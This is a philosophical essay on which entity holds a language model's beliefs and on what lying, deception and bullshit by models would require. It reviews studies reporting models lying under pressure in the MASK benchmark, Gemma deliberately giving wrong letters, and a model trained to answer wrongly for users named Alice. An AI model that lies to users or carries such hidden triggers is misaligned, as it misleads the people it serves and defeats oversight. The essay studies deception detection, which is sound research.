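If Ana names Paris as the capital of France and her sister names New York, they disagree. Two conflicting answers are a contradiction only if the same believer gave both. We rarely have to check this with people, but it is hard to check with a language model because the same weights may be used to answer thousands of users at once, on computers in several cities.

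In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the term "individuation problem" for the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. The question arises even if models don't have minds, because someone who attributes beliefs to a model only as a useful fiction still has to decide which answers to attribute to the same believer.

### The model, the computer and the conversation

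The simplest candidate is the trained model itself, which would make the believer the same in every conversation. If the model answers the same question with "Paris" in one conversation and "New York" in another, its belief can't have changed in between, because its weights stayed the same. It must hold both beliefs, be playing along in at least one conversation, or have no belief about the answer.

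David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin report. A model is an abstract object that needn't be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing a user talks to does. Its behaviour also varies so much between contexts that no coherent description fits it. This last reason shouldn't count for much by itself, because people who contradict themselves don't fit a fully coherent description either. But a model's behaviour varies much more than Lewis's did, since it can write as a physician in one conversation and a paranoid conspiracy theorist in the next.

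Another candidate is a particular computer running the model. Chalmers points out that a provider may process one reply in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and that a single processor may work on many users' conversations at once. If the computer were the believer, the provider's routing would determine whether "Paris" and "New York" came from one believer or two.

Another candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers it runs on. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* illustrates the idea with an example from Chalmers. An Amazon shopping cart runs on many computers around the world, but we still say it exists, since a shopper can put a book in it and find the book there later.

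### Chalmers's threads

Chalmers prefers a slightly different candidate, because a conversation can switch models partway through. Some versions of GPT-5, for example, send individual messages to different internal models, but the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Congdon quotes Chalmers's definition of a thread as a chain of instances, each the successor of the one before. On this definition, one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history, including the latest exchange, as its own context. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, Chalmers describes what we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

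Chalmers compares the question of which entity holds the beliefs to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one self at work and another at home, in the same body. Each character is one person if the body determines identity, but two if memories and other psychological links do. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view, for people and machines alike. On his account, two answers share a subject when a chain of inherited conversation history connects them. "Paris" in one conversation and "New York" in another come from two subjects, whose quasi-beliefs merely disagree. If both answers come up in a single conversation, they have the same subject.

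Regenerating a reply complicates this. Suppose a model answers "Paris", and the user goes back and has it answer the same question again. Both replies continue the same history, but neither continues the other. Smolin and Wilder's experiment had this structure, with several runs branching from the same stretch of reasoning. The definition seems to give two threads with a common past, so a conflict between the two replies would be a disagreement between threads.

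Congdon objects that a shared history guarantees very little. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs may reverse at once, even though the thread continues. He suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of the single token, which results from the weights and the text before it. That division is too fine for attributing beliefs, because "New" and "York" would come from different believers and neither would have answered the question.

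### What connects one answer to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nobody persists through a conversation with a chatbot. He compares it to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at each visit. He argues that a transcript doesn't turn a series of separate computations into one companion, just as detailed notes don't turn the new doctor into the old one. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that the doctors have different brains and different pasts. To match a language model, the new doctor would need the same brain state and history of experience as the old one, and it is less obvious that such a doctor would be someone else.

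Beckmann and Butlin reply that the transcript isn't the only connection. A model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, store two lists of numbers for each token the model processes. One list acts as an index to the kind of information available, and the other holds the information. When the model processes later tokens, it searches the index and uses what it finds. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on each of the 100 earlier tokens through 8 heads in each of 80 layers. That makes 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

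Some of the information a model stores while writing never appears in the text. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of the line. If the provider switched to a different model after "His hunger", the new model couldn't use the numbers Claude had stored, because they work only with the weights that produced them. It would read the transcript and compute its own, and it might end the line with "habit".

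Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably replaces one mind with another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Moving the same model to another computer is less disruptive. The new computer usually has to reprocess the transcript too, but with the same weights it recreates nearly the same internal states.

Beckmann and Butlin's argument assumes that beliefs are internal representations. An interpretationist could reply that when one model replaces another, the new model will say the same things about France as the old one, so it is simpler to treat them as a single believer. So if one model answers "Paris" and its replacement answers "New York" later in the same conversation, Chalmers would count one subject, while Beckmann and Butlin would count two.

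### Personas as believers

Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether the believer could be a persona. In one study they review, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly along a few directions. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation, and the most important corresponded to how close the role was to the usual helpful assistant. Other researchers found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can turn it into a broadly "evil" character.

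Based on such results, Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models may have a few stable personas with their own values and beliefs, and few stable states in between. They admit that the evidence is partial. If they are right, two more entities are candidates for holding the beliefs. An instance-persona is the stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms that produce that persona in every conversation where it appears.

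"Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe has emerged from their conversations, illustrates the model-persona. Suppose a user loses her account, starts again with the same model, and gets the same character back through prompting. It seems natural to say that she has partly recovered Aura, even though the new conversation includes nothing from the old one.

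This candidate could easily hold contradictory beliefs. One user might tell Aura about a recent event while another tells it something incompatible, and a single mind would then believe both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin think this is less strange than it sounds. They picture the mind as many branches from one starting point, and compare the branches to a person who has different beliefs at different times. In both cases, different experiences explain the different beliefs.

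Their reply covers the encyclopedia sentence, which appears in only one of the two conversations. It doesn't cover a model whose weights lead it to name different capitals for the same country in English and Swahili. A model-persona that gave both answers would be a better candidate for a divided believer.

Suppose a model answers a question about France correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili. Treating each conversation as a separate believer does not remove this conflict, because every instance has the same weights, and those weights lead to both answers. If we attribute beliefs on the basis of dispositions or stored representations, one instance may hold both beliefs even if its user only writes in English. Counting instances separately turns a conflict into a disagreement between instances only when the conflict comes from what the conversations contain.

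### Whether a role-player needs beliefs of its own

Perhaps none of the characters has beliefs. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that we describe a chatbot as playing a character. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without attributing the mistake to the actor. In this account, a model starts with many characters that would fit the text so far, and each new word narrows the range, as in improvised theatre. The comparison is limited because an actor has beliefs of his own, while the model is "role play all the way down". Both "Paris" and "New York" would then be lines spoken in character.

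Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, includes the user in the fiction. He treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe and their outputs as meaningful only within it. If so, a chatbot could give both answers without any entity believing either.

In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung try to separate several ideas that researchers call "role play". They attribute the version without an actor to Shanahan and colleagues' original paper, but note that Shanahan's later work may be less sceptical. In a version by Marks and colleagues (2026), the model internally represents what its characters believe, and it is an open question whether the model has beliefs of its own. In another version, which Berger and Dung find implicit in much research on deception, models play parts in some situations and act on their own beliefs in others.

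Whether a role-player needs beliefs depends on whether it plays the part intentionally. A system can produce a character's lines without believing anything. But if it plays the part because it takes the prompt as a request to do so, it needs at least that belief about the prompt. In the France case, the model is a single believer playing a part only if it also believes throughout that Paris is the capital.

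Berger and Dung also distinguish playing a character from realizing one, which means having the character's mental states. Following Chalmers, they connect this distinction to how persistently the model maintains the character. If a model always behaved as the assistant would, an interpretationist would have no reason to call its behaviour pretence, and the assistant's belief about Paris would be the model's own. A model that answers "New York" but drops that answer once the user asks for the real capital looks more like it is playing a part. Nobody has established how persistent a character must be for the model to realize it. Lu and colleagues found that models kept to the assistant character during coding and writing tasks but tended to drift away from it in emotional or philosophical conversations.

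Activations may help where behaviour is ambiguous. Berger and Dung suggest checking whether a model's belief-like states change with its character. If they all change, that supports the view that the model only simulates believers, while any that stay the same count against the idea that everything it does is role play. The results so far are mixed. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in the activations that separates true claims from false ones depends on the active character. But Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth largely intact, while the training that produces "evil" characters changed them more. A model that answers "New York" in a shallow role might therefore still represent Paris as the capital.

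A commenter on the blog pauldfr argues that much of the talk of role play comes from mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs that fits the whole model. The commenter recommends attributing beliefs to separate agents, roughly one per conversation. That would account for differences between conversations, but a model can also adopt and drop a role within a single conversation.

### Paris and New York under each candidate

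Suppose the model answers "Paris" to the plain question and "New York" after the encyclopedia sentence. The number of believers depends on the candidate and on whether the answers come from one conversation or two:

| Candidate | The answers come from separate conversations | The answers come from one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | One believer, divided if it believes both answers | One believer, divided if it believes both answers |
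| Virtual instance | Two believers who disagree | One believer who may have changed its mind, or two if the provider switched models |
| Thread | Two believers who disagree | One believer who may have changed its mind, even if the provider switched models |
| Instance-persona | Two believers who disagree | One believer, or two if the sentence brought on a new persona |
| Model-persona | One believer with two branches, if the same persona gave both answers | One believer who may have changed its mind, or two if the persona changed |

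The table assumes that both answers are sincere. If the model is intentionally playing a part when it answers "New York", there is no conflict of belief, whichever candidate holds the beliefs. Even if the two conversations involve two believers, both believe that Paris is the capital.

The persona candidates have a further complication because the false sentence arrives in the user's message. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin found that the model's persona was active while the model wrote but apparently not while it read the user's message. They prefer to say that the persona persists during reading, because the model is poised to return to it, though one might instead conclude that the persona never read the false sentence.

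### Replacing the human standard

We normally decide whether two answers come from the same person by checking for one body and one memory. Lewis on the train and Lewis on Nassau Street had the same body, and each could remember what the other had said. These two criteria almost always agree, and they outweigh consistency of character. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his head, but he kept his body and his memories, and people usually regard him as the same man.

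In language models, some of the criteria can be met without the others. Separate conversations share general knowledge but no memories. But a persona that appears halfway through a conversation has access to everything before it. Beckmann and Butlin regard this as a real drawback of treating the persona as a new mind.

How a model's answers are connected is a better standard for counting believers than whether they agree. If we counted a new believer wherever two answers conflicted, no believer could contradict itself. Interpretationists such as Goldstein and Lederman look for the entities whose behaviour we can best predict by attributing a simple, coherent set of beliefs to them, although they warn against dividing the system too finely.

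Shared memory is one such connection. To test for it, a researcher could tell the model in one conversation that her train leaves at 9:40, then ask about the train in another. Two ordinary conversations would fail this test. If software copied notes from one to the other, they would pass for whatever the notes contained, so the connection is a matter of degree.

A researcher could also test whether correcting one belief corrects the other. If she persuades the model in one conversation that New York isn't the capital, its answers in the other conversation won't change. But if a model gives different capitals in English and Swahili because it is one believer with divided beliefs, a prompt that brings up both answers should let it use one to correct the other. Success wouldn't prove that there was only one believer, since two people can also correct each other by talking.

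The sisters can affect each other's answers only through what they say and do. Beckmann and Butlin's other small experiment shows how to look for a closer connection. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the Aura persona and shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier words towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The answers therefore depended on the earlier internal states as well as on the transcript.

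The same method would work for the capital of France. After the model has answered "Paris", a researcher could change the stored activations behind that answer to represent New York, leave the word "Paris" in the transcript, and ask where the French parliament meets. If the answer is still Paris, the model may be relying on the transcript, as a new doctor relies on a previous doctor's notes, or retrieving the fact again from its weights. If the answer is New York, the activations behind the first answer also affect the second, which is a reason to attribute both answers to one believer.

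## What a charge of lying assumes about the model

Someone who accuses a model of lying when it answers "New York" assumes that the model has beliefs, that it believed New York was not the capital when it answered, and usually that it wanted somebody to believe otherwise. How much of this she has to show depends on what she means by lying.

### Definitions of lying

Lying is traditionally defined as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) splits this definition into four conditions, which concern the statement, the speaker's belief, the addressee and the intention to deceive.

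A lie doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner called Ibbieta thinks his comrade Gris is hiding with his cousins, so he tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance, Gris really is there. Ibbieta still lied, because he believed his statement was false. A model that mistakenly believed Lyon was the capital of France would also be lying if it told a tourist "Paris" to mislead them. So we can't tell whether a model lied just from whether its answer is correct.

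A speaker can also mislead without lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. Her reply is true, but it misleads John because she went out with Valentino last night. A model that believes Paris is the capital could likewise mislead without lying by answering "The encyclopedia gives New York".

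The condition about intention excludes novelists and actors, who say false things without trying to make anyone believe them. It also excludes a servant who tells a caller "Madam is not at home" when both understand this to mean she doesn't want visitors.

According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have recently argued that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. A typical example is a frightened witness who denies having seen a murder, although the whole court has watched a film of him seeing it. He can't hope to deceive anyone, but many people would still call him a liar. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a definition that covers his denial, since it counts any statement the speaker believes to be false as a lie.

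If we count an actor's lines as statements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that definition makes every actor who plays Iago a liar. We can exclude the actor and still include the witness by requiring an assertion, in which the speaker presents herself as believing what she says.

| Definition | What the speaker does | What she believes at the time | What she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
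| Traditional | Makes a statement to another person | The statement is false | The other person will believe it |
| Ellin's | Makes a statement | The statement is false | No particular effect on the hearer |
| Based on assertion | Presents herself as believing something | It is false | No deception, though she invites the hearer to rely on her |
| Broadest | Anything, including keeping silent | What she wants the hearer to believe is false | The hearer will believe it |

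All four definitions refer to what the speaker believes at the time, so they need care if her beliefs are in fragments. By Lewis's rule, a belief held in one fragment is enough to count as the person's belief. On the train, he would have said that Nassau Street ran north-south, but by this rule he also believed that it ran east-west. If he had told other passengers that it ran north-south, hoping they would believe him, he would have met the traditional definition of lying, although he would plainly have been sincere. To avoid this result, we have to require that the statement be false according to the fragment that guides the speaker when she makes it.

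### A liar's beliefs can be consistent

A successful liar's beliefs don't need to be split into two fragments. Suppose Ana knows that Paris is the capital of France but tells a tourist that the capital is New York. Paris is the capital in every world in her belief state. If she expects the lie to work, then in those same worlds the tourist will believe that New York is the capital. Both can be true in the same world, so her beliefs are consistent.

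The tourist's belief state conflicts with hers, since it contains only worlds where New York is the capital. Ana has to represent his state without adopting it. She therefore has to keep track of three things:

- what is so (Paris is the capital)
- what she says (New York is the capital)
- what the tourist believes, or will believe once she has spoken

If she confused the first with the third, she would start to believe her own lie. If she ignored the third, she could still say something she believed to be false, but she couldn't choose her words for their effect on him.

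Some deceptions also require the deceiver to represent what the other person thinks the deceiver believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crime boss who suspects that one of his men is an informant and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss wants the man to think that his boss believes this, but doesn't expect the man to believe it himself.

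### Whether a model can assert anything

Some philosophers deny that language models can assert anything, which would mean that models can't lie on most definitions of lying. The computer scientist James Hendler argues in the Communications of the ACM article *Would AI Lie to You* that AI systems can't lie because lying requires an intention and they have none.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen, 2026) leaves open whether models have intentions but argues that they can't have intentions about anybody's beliefs. Tiehen starts from the idea that someone who asserts that it is raining intends to make a hearer believe it, partly by getting the hearer to recognise this intention. Having such an intention requires a grasp of what beliefs are, which in Tiehen's view requires understanding what causes them and what they cause. He draws on the computer scientist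 Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn about causes from statistical patterns alone. For example, old church records from Murcia, Spain, show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The pattern doesn't show whether prayer brings rain, or whether droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain.

Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial. The claim also applies less clearly to current assistants than to a network that only predicts text, because developers now train models partly by letting them act and rewarding the results. These models learn from the effects of their own actions as well as from patterns in what others have written.

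Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's intentions determine what her words mean. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car or about footwear, depending on what the speaker intends. They think models have no such intentions, so a model that produces the sentence hasn't said anything about either. An interpretationist could reply that we can ask the model which boot it meant. If it answers that it meant the car's, then suggests looking under the spare wheel, we have the same sort of evidence of an intention that we have with people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably respond that those further words have no meaning either.

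If the sceptics are right, "New York" is never a lie, but a tourist who reads it may still form a false belief. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, therefore defines deception by AI systems using generalised versions of belief and desire, which he thinks are less controversial to attribute to them. Like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, these let us ask what a model is doing before we settle whether it has a mind. We can then test whether a model keeps track of the three things Ana has to keep track of.

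### How models keep Anna's belief apart from the facts

A model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) investigated how models do this, using Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. When the question was about Anna, the models gave her colour in 82 to 100% of cases and hardly ever gave the real one.

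A network might store each colour with a label, such as "blue, according to Anna", or it might store the colours without labels and use something else to select the right one when it is asked a question. To find out which, the researchers copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another.

Steele and colleagues first looked for a part of the model that controls which colour it names when asked about Anna's belief. Copying this part from a prompt with a red cup into one with a blue cup changed the answer from blue to red. The copying had 87 to 95% as much effect on answers about the real colour, so the part seems to hold a colour without determining whose view the colour belongs to. They call it the value slot.

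They then tested the activations at the end of the question. They copied a small part of these from a prompt about somebody's belief that a different object had a different colour, say green, into a question about the cup. The model answered with the colour that Anna believed the cup to be, not green, so the copied part did not carry a colour. When they copied the corresponding part from a prompt about reality, the model gave the cup's real colour. This happened in every case. The researchers call these parts routers because they select which colour the model reads out.

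The models have separate routers for belief and reality. Substituting one for the other produced at most 16% of the proper effect in the three main models. The models also depend on these routers in normal operation. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 lowered its accuracy about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router lowered its accuracy about the real colour from 100% to 2%.

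Liars often have to work out what somebody believes without being told. In another test, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. Models with 7 billion parameters gave the correct answer, that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, their answer changed in about 99% of cases. Models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable, and some tended to repeat whichever colour came last.

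The crime boss's trick requires a belief about a belief, which models have handled less reliably. In a summary of the work, Steele and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified what one character thinks another thinks about the cup 9% of the time before assistant training and 94% afterwards. But a prompt that guided the earlier version through the reasoning raised its accuracy to 100%, so it had mostly lacked a way to show the ability.

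These results show that a network can keep two incompatible claims about one cup available without mixing them up. But the model has just read both claims in its prompt, including "In reality the cup is red." A model that lies about France has to keep what it learned in training separate from what it says and what its reader believes. Reporting Anna's belief is also easier than using it to decide what to tell her. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found count as beliefs.

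### Why models deny that users believe false things

A liar usually deceives the person she is talking to, and models have had more trouble with their users' beliefs than with those of third parties. Suzgun and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about their journal article. Models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the false belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy fell by only 1.6%. For older models, the figures were 38.6% and 15.5%.

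The newer models can therefore represent a false belief, at least when the belief is Mary's. When the user held the false belief, they tended to correct it instead of acknowledging that the user held it. If someone writes "I believe that the capital of France is New York. Do I believe that?", the right answer is yes, but a model may reply that the capital is Paris.

Nguyen and Salim, who attribute this failure to confusion about the task, show how much it depends on the wording. They tried 18 ways of expressing a belief on ten models whose weights are public. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when the claim was false than when it was true. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

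The models' written reasoning supports the diagnosis. When a model set out in its reasoning to check a false claim, its final answer was right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when it didn't. For expressions such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37%. Nguyen and Salim also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the false claim while it answered. It then acknowledged the user's belief 71% of the time instead of 59%, and was nearly as good as before at saying whether the claim was true. The same change did little for the other nine models.

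A model that fails such a question may therefore still have the information about its user needed to deceive her. It may also do worse on the question because of its tendency to correct mistakes, which usually makes it more honest.

### How MASK measures lying

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, aim to measure lying separately from ignorance. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to make someone accept it as true. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact, for instance by having it write for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally.

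The neutral prompts are meant to reveal what the model believes. The researchers ask for the fact three times and, for yes/no questions, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. Another language model extracts what each response implies about the fact, and a program compares the results. If the tested model answers "Paris" to every neutral question and "New York" under pressure, the researchers count that as a lie, and if it dodges the question under pressure, they count that as evasion. In a sample of 150 examples, this automatic procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

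The researchers tried to write prompts that ruled out some other explanations. They left out claims that "new evidence" supports the falsehood, because such claims might change what a model believes. They also left out obviously fictional settings and matters of opinion.

They tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Many of the responses that weren't lies were evasive, so none of the models whose results they break down was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

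Models trained with more computing power knew more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. The lower honesty may partly reflect how the researchers count lies. They can count an answer as a lie only if the model's neutral answers about that fact agree, and larger models more often give answers that agree. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief in 60% of examples and the larger one in 90%, they will lie in 30% and 45% of all examples, even though they are equally inclined to lie. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by also calculating a rate that leaves out examples without a consistent belief.

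To check their labels, the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its statement had been true, using a prompt designed to remove the pressure and take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as lying or honest.

Ren and colleagues build the intention to deceive into MASK's scenarios rather than testing for it, by choosing situations where a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. The benchmark therefore directly shows that a model gives one answer in neutral contexts and another under pressure. In Elga and Rayo's terms, these are two rows of an access table. To call the difference a lie, we have to assume that the model still held the belief in the neutral row when it was under pressure.

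### When a prompt changes the belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this assumption can be false. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini says it is Qwen with these instructions and Gemini without them, so it looks as if it is lying about its identity. But getting it to drop the claim took conclusive evidence, and ordinary questions weren't enough. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its answer was honest.

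Gemini may only have been following instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because the effect was weaker when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen or to play a less plausible character. Even so, this case differs from that of the French capital, because a model has little evidence of which model it is beyond its training and its instructions, and developers do put this information in the instructions. It has read in many texts that Paris is the capital of France. An instruction could therefore reasonably change its view of its own name, while a sentence about New York should not change its view of the French capital. Smith and colleagues suggest that how strongly a model believes a prompt may depend on how plausible the prompt is.

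Role play causes the opposite problem, because a model may say something false without trying to deceive anyone. In one MASK example, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which someone trying to deceive the President wouldn't do. By MASK's rules, the response is a lie, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise.

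They also asked models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Most models judged most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would be likely to write a MASK prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The traditional definition of lying requires the liar to address someone she hopes to convince. If a model takes the President to be a character in a researcher's test, it may have no such person in mind. However, asking about plausibility may itself make a model suspicious, so these answers don't show what it assumed while talking to the President.

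Smith and colleagues found that Gemini almost always dropped its MASK role once they told it to stop role-playing. Ren and colleagues take GPT-4o's admissions that its statements were false as signs that it had lied, but it may instead have been playing a role that it then dropped. The admissions do count against the idea that the prompts had changed the model's beliefs, since a model that had come to believe its statement would have no reason to take it back.

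Finally, a false statement may be a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, the second explanation seems better. Researchers have also trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Nothing suggests that the model wants Alice to believe anything. It might even treat the name as changing which answer is right.

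One kind of response from Gemma 3 27B resembles a lie in some respects. A user told it that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a weapon, and that he would accept only a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose. It apparently knew that the letter was wrong, but somebody who wants to deceive you doesn't immediately admit it. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while obeying the instruction about the letter. They add that it might instead have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to leave out its usual explanation.

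Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to a difference between models and animals. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants. A dog that wants food and digs under a tree probably believes there is a bone there. With a language model, we are unsure what it believes and what it wants. It may say "New York" because it believes that Paris is the capital and wants to please the user, or because it believes that New York is the capital and wants to inform the user. To learn what it believes, we have to change what it has reason to want and see how its answers change.

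### Telling a lie from a changed belief

Suppose a model takes part in a quiz. Its instructions quote the encyclopedia that gives New York as the capital of France, and explain that its team will win if a rival gets the capital wrong. The rival asks for help, and the model tells him that the capital is New York. The researcher now varies the situation:

| Variation | The model was lying | The encyclopedia changed its belief | It has a trained response to the encyclopedia sentence |
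|---|---|---|---|
| The model also fills in its own team's answer sheet | Writes Paris | Writes New York | Writes New York |
| The person asking is a teammate | Says Paris | Says New York | Says New York |
| The rival has an atlas open at France | Has less reason to say New York | Says New York | Says New York |
| The prompt adds that the encyclopedia is a parody | Says New York to the rival | Says Paris | Says New York |

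The first three variations don't change the evidence about France, only what the model stands to gain from its answer or what the rival can find out. A belief about the capital shouldn't depend on either. If the model says "New York" to a rival in 19 runs out of 20, but to a teammate in only one, the encyclopedia can't simply have changed what the model believes. The parody does change the evidence, so it should affect a model that believed the encyclopedia but not one that never did.

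A new prompt can still change more than the researcher intends. Telling the model that a teammate is asking might lead it to read the encyclopedia sentence more carefully and stop believing it. She could check this by having the model record the capital, under both versions of the prompt, for a scorekeeper who has no stake in the result. If the model records "Paris" both times, its belief about France probably stayed the same.

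The table has no column for role play because a character who lies behaves much as a liar does. They differ in whom the model is trying to mislead. The researcher could ask the model, outside the quiz, for an accurate account of what it had told the rival and why. A model that was only playing a part should readily say that its answer was false. If it told her the answer was correct, though it had written Paris on its answer sheet, she would have better reason to think it was trying to deceive her too. If it admitted the answer was false, it might still have lied to the rival, since a person who cheats in a quiz may happily admit it to a friend.

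Activations could add to this evidence. Probes for truth have the weaknesses we have already seen, but a researcher could instead use Steele and colleagues' routers. After the model has read the encyclopedia sentence, the researcher would copy a reality router into the question about the capital. If the answer changes from New York to Paris, the model still had Paris available as the fact and was answering on some other basis. It might have been lying or playing along, but it hadn't adopted the encyclopedia's claim. If the answer stays the same, a changed belief becomes more likely. Steele and colleagues have so far tested these routers only with facts stated in the prompt, so someone would first have to show that they also work for facts learned in training.

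Fragmented beliefs and lying would lead to different behavior in the quiz. If a rival's presence activates a fragment in which New York is the capital of France, and a teammate's presence activates one in which it is Paris, then the New York fragment should also guide whatever else the model does about France while the rival is there. If the model instead tells the rival "New York" and writes "Paris" on its own answer sheet in the same response, a single belief that the capital is Paris, together with a wish to win, explains both answers.

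## What charges of bullshit and hallucination assume

In the quiz, a liar needs a view about which answer is right so that she can give a different one. Another contestant might not bother to think about the question. He says "New York" because it sounds confident, and he would have said "Paris" just as readily. He isn't lying, because he doesn't believe that New York is wrong. Philosophers call this kind of talk bullshit, following Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" (1986).

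People accuse language models of bullshitting and, even more often, of "hallucinating". Neither charge requires a model to hold two contradictory beliefs, and some versions don't require it to have any beliefs. If one of these versions explains a wrong answer, we don't need to suppose that the model's beliefs are divided into fragments.

### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt thought that honest speakers and liars both pay attention to the truth, one to convey it and the other to hide it. A bullshitter ignores it and chooses his words for their effect. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading writes whatever will make him sound well informed, and some of it may happen to be true.

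The student is also deceiving his teacher, though not necessarily about the book. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on what a bullshitter misrepresents: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student wants his teacher to think he is reporting what he learned, when he is only filling the page.

Wyatt's talk on language models and bullshit, *Output first*, states the account as two conditions. A bullshitter asserts something without caring whether it is true, and he intends to deceive his audience about this indifference. Neither condition concerns what he believes about the subject. The contestant may believe the capital is Paris, believe it is Lyon, or have no opinion, and none of this influences his answer.

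### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit fits chatbots better than lying or hallucination does. They observe that some of Frankfurt's examples involve no deception. In one, Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him when she was ill that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was not trying to mislead him about how much she knew about such dogs.

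"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is trying to do, and soft bullshit if he doesn't. Hard bullshit meets both of Frankfurt's conditions.

They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, and so produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which aims at text that reads as if a person wrote it. True sentences are often convincing, so such a system, like a good human bullshitter, will be right more often than chance while still being indifferent to the truth.

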